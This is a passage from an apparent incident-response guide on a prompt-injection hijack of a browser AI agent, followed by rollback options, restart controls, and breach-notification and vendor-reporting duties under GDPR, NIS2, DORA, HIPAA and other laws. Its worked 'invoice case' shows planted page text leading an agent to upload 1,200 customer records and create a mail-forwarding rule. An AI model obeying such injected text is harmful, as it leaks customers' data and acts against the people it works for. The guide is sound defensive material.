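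Undoing an agent's change can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which a file was edited again after the agent changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all eight. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's change and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. Where both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the decision to a person. Similarly, before changing a value back in accounting records, the team should confirm that it is still the value the agent entered.

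### Rollback tools and other companies' applications

Several research systems automate the work of undoing an agent's actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a tool that logs an agent's actions and, when a task can't be rescued, compensates for them in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two others. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step while planning the task, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the other agents' actions.

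Rollback tools are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Even fewer could reverse an effect outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

The main obstacle to undoing a browser agent's actions is that the company doesn't run most of the applications involved. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), rollback requires the systems an agent acts on to offer a compensating action for each change. A browser agent uses buttons designed for people, and many have no matching "undo". The record of the agent's actions may also be too incomplete to reverse them. For example, OpenAI keeps no separate, complete record of the Codex extension's actions in Chrome, only the activity that became part of the task's context. A rollback tool that worked through the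 employee's browser would also need the sessions that the response team has just ended.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before any destructive action, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee reversing sent emails or requests to outside services. It recommends human approval for those actions instead. For most companies, the practical tools are those already in each application, such as version history, a recycle bin or an administrator's restore command. The agent inventory should list how long each tool keeps old data.

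### A flaw that stays open

After most break-ins, a company returns a system to service once it has fixed the flaw that let the attacker in. If a malicious extension hijacked the agent, the team can remove the extension. Prompt injection in general has no equivalent fix, because the model processes requests and web pages together. The vendor can block the text that succeeded, but a differently worded text may still work.

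The Washington article says there is no clear way to solve the problems the researchers found without reducing what the browsers can do. Restricting what a hijacked agent can carry from one site to another would partly help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, added such a restriction to BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and report that the agent remained useful and was only slightly slower. The restriction limits the damage from a hijack but doesn't prevent one, and a company can't add it to Chrome or Edge by itself.

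Evidence for other safeguards is patchy. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claimed links between an attack and a safeguard against it. The sources had directly tested only 278 of those links (42%), and strong protection was uncommon.

The company therefore has to accept a weaker condition for restarting the agent: the known attack no longer works, and an unknown one could not do as much damage as this one did.

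### Conditions for a restart

Site access should be narrower than before. Anthropic lets administrators set one list of allowed or blocked sites for both its Chrome extension and the browser built into its desktop app. OpenAI offers separate rules for visiting a site, uploading files and downloading them, and a block overrides any conflicting permission. In the invoice case, an allowlist without the attacker's website would have stopped the submission at 09:09. A ban on file uploads might not have stopped it, because the agent put the records into a form. The allowlist would not have stopped the forwarding rule, since the mail site would have been on it.

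Administrators should also recheck the default settings. Anthropic's instructions used to list the built-in browser as off by default on Enterprise plans, but now list it as on.

The second condition is human approval for risky actions. Changing the default approval mode may not impose this on the employee whose agent was hijacked. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the change doesn't affect people who have already picked a mode, or tasks already on a schedule. The team has to check the affected account and its scheduled tasks individually.

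Approvals also take time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have required permission. A rule limited to high-severity actions would have paused 9 of the 29 attacks that they could tie to a particular action, and would have produced about 0.9 requests per harmless run. A stricter rule that also required approval before the agent contacted an unapproved destination after reading data would have paused all 29, with about 1.6 requests per run.

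The result for 11 of those 29 attacks depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. That is reasonable for browser agents, since Trail of Bits leaked data through web addresses alone. But the recordings all come from one older model, and a replay can't show whether a user would have refused the request.

Signed-out browsing is the easiest of the conditions to meet. OpenAI advises using its separate in-app browser first for public pages that need no login. An agent could read the supplier's page there without access to the employee's mailbox. The employee should then copy only the figures the task needs into the signed-in task, because pasting the whole page would include the planted text.

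Finally, the team should replay the attack on a test account, using the page text saved in the trace. If the attack fails repeatedly, that is encouraging but not conclusive. The test should continue into a second session, because an agent may save an instruction in one session and act on it in a later one. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, separately tracks whether an agent encounters an instruction, keeps it and later acts on it.

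The team should then directly tell the test agent to submit the records and create the rule. If the site list and approval settings block these actions, they will also block them when an attacker finds new wording.

### Whether to block browser agents altogether

In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner told security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. Its reasons included prompt injection, mistaken purchases, and company data going to the vendors' cloud services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Gartner added that companies with a low tolerance for risk might have to keep the block for longer. Kohlbrenner also said after the Washington tests that "browser agents aren't ready for the public."

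Opponents of bans argue that they don't last. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser and adopt the tools in a measured way. The assessment may be difficult because vendors won't let customers inspect their models, according to security specialists interviewed by TechNewsWorld. Another interviewee expected employees to try the browsers at home and then bring the habit to work, which a ban on company computers wouldn't prevent.

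Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) objects that prompt injection threatens all AI agents, not only those in browsers. This is true, but it is a reason for caution with the other agents too, and a company can more easily give those agents their own accounts.

Since Gartner gave its advice, Chrome and Edge have built in agents, and others now come as extensions or desktop apps, so blocking a few unusual browsers no longer keeps agents out. Supervision has also improved. Administrators couldn't set site lists for OpenAI's Atlas, but they can for its successors. Harmonic Security reports that Anthropic's compliance export now covers Cowork, although Anthropic's audit log still doesn't.

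Newer models resist known attacks better, but the underlying weakness remains. In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that existing agentic browsers frequently broke the same-origin policy, even when not under attack.

Gartner's advice was sensible for products that a company could barely supervise. With today's controls, it makes more sense to decide whether to allow an agent on each account based on what a hijack could do there. If an agent can only draft entries in a test ledger, someone can reverse its mistakes. A company should block agents from accounts with access to customer files unless it can restrict where they send data, because a disclosure can't be undone. A company that can't enforce such limits, or can't obtain the agent's records, still has good reason to block browser agents everywhere.

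### Remedies in the invoice case

| Action | Can it be undone? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the mailbox and opens the customer file | Not fully: nothing changed there, but the contents reached the vendor | Ask the vendor to delete them once nobody needs the trace as evidence |
| It submits 1,200 customer records to an outside website | No | Ask the site's operator and hosting company to remove the data and preserve their logs |
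| It creates the forwarding rule | The setting, exactly | Save a copy of the rule, delete it and send a test message |
| The rule forwards 38 messages | No | Read all 38, then change any password and cancel any login link they contain |
| It may have saved the planted text in its memory | Yes, if the team finds every copy | Delete everything saved since 09:03 and check later sessions |

The 38 messages need attention the same afternoon. If one contains a working password-reset link for the expenses application, the attacker can still use it, even though the team has ended every session.

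The invoice still needs reconciling, which the employee does by hand. The supplier's page is no longer trustworthy, so the employee confirms the bank details by calling the supplier at the number in the company's own records.

When the agent returns to service, it works in a separate browser profile signed in only to the accounting application, and the employee must approve any payment change. It reads supplier pages in a signed-out browser and has no access to mail or customer files. This makes the job slower, because the employee has to find the purchase order and pass it to the agent. If that takes longer than reconciling the invoice by hand, the company should not use the agent for this task.

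## Who must be told, and by when

After the remedies in the invoice case, an outsider still has 1,200 customer records and 38 messages, so the company may have to notify a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency, its investors, its business customers and the people named in the file. Some of the deadlines may start while the security team is still investigating.

Most of these duties depend on the harm and the kind of organisation that suffered it, so they would be much the same if an employee had emailed the customer file to the wrong address. The lawyers mainly need to know whose data it was, where it went and which sector the company works in. The agent's role belongs in the explanation, but it seldom determines whether the company has to report the incident.

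### The main incident laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every company that handles personal data in the EU. The UK kept a close copy of the law after leaving the EU. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the invoice case, the company is the controller of its customer file, and the agent's vendor is normally a processor.

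Two other EU laws apply by sector. NIS2 is a cybersecurity directive for medium-sized and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport, health and digital services. DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, which follow its reporting rules instead of those in NIS2. The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so a company there has to check the rules for listed companies, for health data and for each state where affected people live.

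| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The company becomes aware | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Type of breach, approximate numbers of people and records, contact point, likely consequences, measures taken |
| GDPR Article 34 | Breach likely to cause a high risk to people | The company becomes aware | Without undue delay | The people affected | The same points in plain language, without the numbers |
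| NIS2 Article 23 | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month after that for a final report | National cybersecurity response team or authority; customers where appropriate | First whether the cause looks malicious, then severity and technical signs, finally the root cause |
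| DORA Article 19 | Major technology incident at a financial firm | The firm classifies it as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month later | Financial supervisor; clients if it affects their financial interests | Description, classification criteria met, other countries affected, later the cause and cost |
| UK GDPR | As in the EU | The company becomes aware | 72 hours; people without undue delay | Information regulator; the people affected | As in the EU |
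| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Incident that is material to a listed company's investors | The company decides that it is material | Four business days | Public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| HIPAA | Breach of unsecured health information | Discovery, or the day the organisation should have discovered it | 60 days at most; a yearly report to the health department if fewer than 500 people | Patients, the US health department, and the media if over 500 residents of one state | What happened, the dates, types of data, what patients should do, the response |
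| New York breach law | Access to or acquisition of listed private data | Discovery | 30 days | Residents, attorney general and other state agencies | Types of data and contact details |
| California breach law | Acquisition of listed personal data | Discovery or notice of the breach | 30 days; a copy to the attorney general within 15 days of that if over 500 residents | Residents, attorney general | What happened, what data, what the company is doing, what residents can do |
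| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Qualifying incident in critical infrastructure | The organisation reasonably believes that it occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after any ransom payment | CISA | Final rule pending |

Article 33 of the GDPR lets a company send an incomplete notification and add the rest in phases. A company that misses the 72-hour deadline must explain why. Every company must also keep an internal record of all breaches, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check the decision later. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

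Every US state has a breach law, and most list the types of data they cover, typically a name combined with a social security number, a driving licence number or the credentials for a financial account. Exposure of a file of names and email addresses can therefore require a report in Germany but not in most US states.

The SEC's deadline is unusual because it runs from the date a listed company decides that an incident is material. The rule also requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, so that it cannot put off reporting indefinitely. Foreign companies listed in the United States generally report on a different form, 6-K.

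### What had changed by December 2026

Two EU proposals share the name "digital omnibus", and only the one on AI has become law. The other would amend the GDPR. According to Conventus Law, it would require reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours. For an alert at 11:40 on a Tuesday, the deadline would move from Friday to Saturday. Many cases in which an agent only read a file would no longer need a report.

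None of this applies yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold both stand. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In early November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed that no obligation had changed.

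The proposal would also let companies send several kinds of incident report through one EU portal. The member states prefer an entry point in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so a company with offices across Europe should not plan around a single form. In June the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted a common breach template for consultation, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. A team can already use the draft as a checklist of the facts it will need.

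In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. The Bill is due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would also require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to identify and notify customers who were probably harmed. An agent vendor in one of those groups would have to notify the companies using its agent that were probably harmed.

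CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure, needs a final rule before its reporting duties apply. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) points out that the rule's scope is still open, although the deadlines are settled. A hospital or power company can therefore put the 72-hour reporting deadline into its plan now, but it can't yet be certain which incidents will count.

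### When a company becomes aware

Under the GDPR, a company becomes aware of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022*. After a suspicious log entry or other alert, the company may investigate for a short time to find out whether a breach has occurred, and the notification clock does not run during that investigation. But the investigation has to start promptly, so a company can't delay the clock by leaving an alert unread over a weekend.

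The guidelines give examples that also apply to agents. If an outsider tells a company that it has received a customer's data by mistake and supplies proof, the company is aware at once. If a company detects a possible intrusion, it becomes aware when its checks confirm that someone reached personal data. It doesn't need to know how many people are affected or who did it, since it can report those facts in a later phase.

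The European Commission's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud companies and other digital providers use nearly the same test. HIPAA is stricter because its notification period starts on the day the organisation would have discovered the breach with reasonable diligence, so an unopened alert can start it.

In Europe, the two hours and 29 minutes between the forwarding rule and the alert in the invoice case do not count toward the 72-hour notification deadline. The authority may still ask why nobody was watching for such rules, because Article 32 of the GDPR separately requires adequate security.

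Companies probably miss the deadline most often because, once they are aware of the incident, people argue over the wording of the notice. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after finding its model's false tip to them, and a delay that long would overrun a 72-hour limit by six days. The plan should name the person who decides when the company counts as aware, and that person should write down the time and the evidence.

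### Whether a hijack is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Sending a customer file to an outsider plainly qualifies. An agent that overwrites customers' addresses also causes a breach, even if no data leaves the company. Four other situations are harder to classify.

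#### The agent read records, but nothing left

If the team had stopped the agent at 09:07, after it opened the customer file but before it submitted anything, the safer view would be that a breach took place but caused little risk. The company would then record the breach internally and not report it, provided that its logs show no data left the company. The company could instead argue that no unauthorised person had access, because the employee was allowed to open the file, the agent worked in the employee's session, and no outsider saw the contents. That argument is weak, because the permission covered the employee's work, and an outsider's text caused the access.

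US laws differ on whether access to data is enough to require notification. California's law requires acquisition, which is hard to show if the data wasn't moved. New York's also covers access, and lets a company consider signs that someone without valid authorisation viewed, used or altered the data. HIPAA makes an exception for unintentional access by staff acting in good faith and within their authority. A hospital would have difficulty applying this exception to a hijacked agent, because it is hard to argue that an agent following a stranger's instructions is acting within its authority.

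#### The data reached only the vendor

Whatever the agent reads normally goes to the vendor's servers. If the vendor is a processor under a contract that covers this kind of data, it has promised to keep the data confidential and to use it only as the company directs. The EDPB accepts that a trustworthy recipient can make harm unlikely, although the incident still counts as a breach. The company should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that nobody looked at the data and that the vendor will delete it after the investigation.

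The result changes if the employee ran the agent under a personal account. The company then has no contract with the vendor for this work, and the consumer terms may let the vendor keep the data or train models on it. For health data in the United States, the missing contract is itself a problem, because HIPAA requires a written agreement with any supplier that handles patients' information. The first thing to check is therefore which account the agent ran under.

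#### The logs cannot settle whether data left

A hijacked agent may have sent customer names to an outside site as part of a web address, but if the network log records only the domain, the company can't confirm this from the log. Under the GDPR, it has to weigh how likely disclosure was and how much harm it would do. In the EDPB's example of a lost, unencrypted USB stick, the company may never learn whether anyone read the data, but it still has to report the loss, and the deadline runs from when it notices the stick is missing.

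The comparison with a lost USB stick isn't exact, because the agent's data may never have left the company's control. But a company that can't rule out disclosure of sensitive data to an attacker should report a suspected breach, since an unreported breach that comes to light a year later is harder to explain. If the investigation later finds no breach, the company can update the authority, and the EDPB confirms that there is no penalty for such a report.

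HIPAA presumes that impermissible access to or disclosure of health data is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The organisation has to consider the kind of data, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. A missing log makes a low probability harder to show. New York and California also require notice when a company reasonably believes that someone obtained the data, even if it has no proof.

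#### The vendor knew first

A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it. On that reading, if a vendor spots a hijack on Monday and phones the company on Thursday, the company still has its full 72 hours, starting on Thursday.

A company shouldn't rely too heavily on the notification deadline starting only when its processor reports a breach. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had made some private tweets public. Twitter's US company, the processor, recognised on 3 January 2019 that the bug might be a reportable breach but didn't tell the Irish company, the controller, until 7 January. The Irish company notified the commission the next day. The commission held that the controller should have known by 3 January, because the delay came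 from a failure in its own arrangements with the processor.

Those two companies belonged to the same group, so an authority might be more lenient with a customer that has no say in how its vendor works. But a customer that never agreed a notice period or gave the vendor a working contact would have trouble defending the delay. The risk is greater under HIPAA, because the vendor's knowledge counts as the customer's own if the vendor is legally its agent. The SEC's rule covers systems a listed company uses as well as those it owns, so it also applies to incidents in a vendor's cloud.

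### Laws written for AI

A few laws apply only when AI is involved. They were written mainly for the companies that build AI systems, and will rarely cover an employer whose agent leaks a customer file.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest |
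| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the model | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, or injuries after stolen model weights or loss of control; also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
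| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The omnibus that did pass delayed parts of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the change postpones the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it has practically nothing to apply to because no system is yet classified as high-risk.

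Even after those dates, an agent that reconciles invoices would not normally be high-risk. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants and deciding who gets credit, so an agent that screens job applications for a personnel department could be covered. The company would then be a deployer, and would have to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities. If the company puts a general agent to a high-risk use that the vendor never intended, it could also become the provider itself, with the full duty to report.

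Under the omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises vendors that build an agent on their own general-purpose model and receives their serious incident reports, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. National authorities generally remain responsible for agents built on another company's model.

The California and New York laws apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and a company doesn't become a developer by using their products. The invoice case also wouldn't count as an incident for the vendor under either law, because nobody died or was injured and the loss is far below the catastrophic scale the laws cover. The AI-specific laws therefore don't require either the company or the vendor to report it. Nearly all the reporting duties come from the general laws in the first table.

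### The clocks in the invoice case

Suppose the file holds names, email addresses and bank account numbers for 900 people in Germany and 300 in New York. The team has matched the agent trace with the network log by 13:05. At 14:00, the file's owner confirms that the data belongs to real customers, and the company formally records the loss.

| Duty | Counting from the 11:40 alert | Counting from 14:00 |
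|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, if the company is covered | Wednesday 11:40 | Wednesday 14:00 |
| NIS2 notification, if the company is covered | Friday 11:40 | Friday 14:00 |
| GDPR notification | Friday 11:40 | Friday 14:00 |
| DORA first report, if the company is a financial firm and classifies the incident as major at 14:00 | Tuesday 18:00 | Tuesday 18:00 |
| New York notice | Thursday, 30 days later | Thursday, 30 days later |
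| SEC filing, if the company is listed and the incident is material | Runs from neither time | Runs from neither time |

The later starting point gains two hours and 20 minutes, about 3% of the 72 hours, and it is hard to defend. By 11:48, the analyst knew that a rule was forwarding a finance mailbox to an outside address and that the employee denied creating it. Business email nearly always contains personal data, so once the message log showed that the rule had forwarded anything, the company had reasonable certainty of a breach. It learned of the customer file later, but one notification can cover both losses, and the earlier one determines the deadline. Even for the file alone, an authority would probably choose 13:05 over 14:00 as the starting point.

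Counting from the alert at 11:40 is the sensible rule, even though it is arguably too early because nobody had checked the alert by then. It avoids disputes about when the clock started and loses very little time. An EU regulation of 1971 on time limits leaves out the hour in which the triggering event falls, so awareness at 11:40 would give the company until noon on Friday. The company should treat the extra 20 minutes as spare time. Weekend hours count, so an alert on a Thursday afternoon would put the deadline on Sunday.

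The company clearly has to notify the authority under the GDPR, because an attacker deliberately sought out a customer list, and names with bank account numbers are useful for fraud. The same facts suggest a high risk, so the company should also tell the 900 people in Germany. It should probably tell the other 300 too, because the GDPR covers data that the German office handles wherever the customer lives. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021* discuss a similar attack, in which someone changed mailbox rules to forward messages about invoices and payments. The board calls for notifying both the authority and the employees whose details were in those messages.

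A first notification to the regulator on Wednesday morning could say that an outside website received about 1,200 records and 38 forwarded emails, and list what the company has done since. It should separate recorded facts from inferences, using the grades in the team's timeline. For example, it could say, "The upload was slightly larger than the file, so we assume that it contained every record." The nature of the breach includes how it happened, so the notification should explain that planted text hijacked an AI agent. It should not accuse the supplier, which may be a victim too.

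Whether the New York customers must be told is less certain, because the state's law covers a bank account number without a password only if someone could use the number alone to get into the account. The lawyers have a month to settle this, but if the German customers get a letter in the first week, there is little to gain from making the New York customers wait.

If the company is listed in the United States, the loss of 1,200 records is unlikely to be material by itself, but it might be if those customers account for most of the company's revenue. If the company decided on Wednesday that the loss was material, its filing would be due the following Tuesday. A bank would have the least time. If it classified the incident as major at 14:00, its first report would be due at 18:00 the same day, while the security team was still reading the 38 messages.

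### Customers and other contract partners

Contracts can set shorter deadlines than any of these laws. A business customer's contract may require notice within 24 hours of any *suspected* incident involving its data. In the invoice case, that period would have started no later than 11:48, when the analyst recorded a suspected loss. If the company handles data on a customer's behalf, it is the processor for that data and must notify the customer without undue delay, even if the contract sets no deadline. The customer then has its own 72 hours and will need the facts in a form it can pass on.

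The sales or legal department should keep a list of each large customer's notice period, what triggers it and whom to contact, with the shortest period at the top. There won't be time to read hundreds of contracts during an incident. The list should also include the insurer, since some policies don't cover costs the company incurs before reporting a claim.

After a theft like this one, the attacker can send customers a convincing fake notice with a link to a false login page, because they have the customers' email addresses and some of the company's real correspondence. Many people are already suspicious of messages, and Business Quarter reports a survey in which 46% of UK adults had questioned whether one they received was genuine. The survey comes from Exclaimer, which sells email products, but its advice is sound. It recommends setting up trusted channels in advance and giving recipients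 a separate way to check a warning.

In the invoice case, the notice should contain no links and ask for no passwords. It can refer customers to a statement on the company's website and to the phone number on their last paper invoice. It should also warn them that the attacker's most likely next step is a message that appears to come from the company and announces new bank details. The company should phone the supplier whose page held the planted text, because other visitors' agents may be reading it at that moment.

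### Reporting the flaw to the vendor

The vendor already knows about the incident if the company has asked it to preserve the trace. That request goes to a support or legal team, which may never pass it to the engineers who could block the attack. A separate flaw report should contain:

- the page text exactly as the model received it, taken from the trace
- the product, its version, the model and the browser
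- the employee's request and the agent's actions, with times in UTC
- any warning or approval prompt that appeared, or the fact that none did
- the results of replaying the attack on a test account

The report to the vendor should leave out customer records. It should also leave out the employee's name, unless the vendor needs it to find the task. Some vendors accept reports only through a bug bounty programme, whose terms may forbid the reporter to discuss the flaw. The company must remain free to describe the flaw to regulators and customers, so a lawyer should read those terms before anyone accepts them.

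Since 11 September 2026, such a report may also start legal deadlines for the vendor. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to the national response team where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, at the same time, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Heaton, *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, 2026). Manufacturers submit them through a new ENISA platform (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026).

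The Act covers products, including installed applications, but not pure services. A desktop app or a browser with a built-in agent seems to be a product. A cloud browser is harder to classify, because remote processing can count as part of a product that depends on it. Whether a successful prompt injection counts as an exploited vulnerability under the Act is also debatable. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include susceptibility to prompt injection. But every agent on the market has this weakness to some degree, and a manufacturer could reasonably object that it can't file a new report for each malicious page. The case for reporting is stronger when there is a specific failure, such as planted text suppressing an approval prompt. If the reporting duty applies, the manufacturer must also inform affected users, so the company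 may receive a notice in return.

Some vendors may not respond to reports of hijacks, as several researchers have found. A company in the EU can then ask its national response team to act as an intermediary, a role these teams have under NIS2. The team will keep the reporter's name confidential on request.

### Sharing with other defenders

Other companies that buy from the same supplier may have agents reading the same page. Warning them could prevent more harm than any of the compulsory reports, which reach the public slowly or not at all. Many industries have information-sharing groups for this purpose, and in the EU, NIS2 allows any organisation to report voluntarily to its national response team.

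In the United States, CISA accepts voluntary reports from any organisation. Mascellino reports that its new form, in use since November 2026, includes questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A hijacked agent fits none of these categories neatly. Planted text resembles social engineering but deceives a model instead of a person, so the organisation should explain this in plain words rather than rely on the category. A federal programme for critical infrastructure information can protect the report from public disclosure.

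The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other, provided they have removed unrelated personal data. This protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to CyberEyeQ. Infrastructure operators' associations have asked for a ten-year extension, as Geller reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026). If the law lapses, companies may still share, but their lawyers will probably want to approve each message first, and a warning delayed by three days is much less useful.

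The most useful details to share are the address of the outside website, the address that received the forwarded mail, the location of the planted text and the text itself. The planted text is still dangerous, because if a company pastes it into an email, a recipient's own agent may read it and obey it. It is safer to send the text in a password-protected file, with a warning in the covering message not to open it with an AI assistant. The two outside addresses don't carry this risk, and they are enough for a recipient to search its own logs. The company in the invoice case could therefore send them on Tuesday afternoon, as soon as it has told the supplier.
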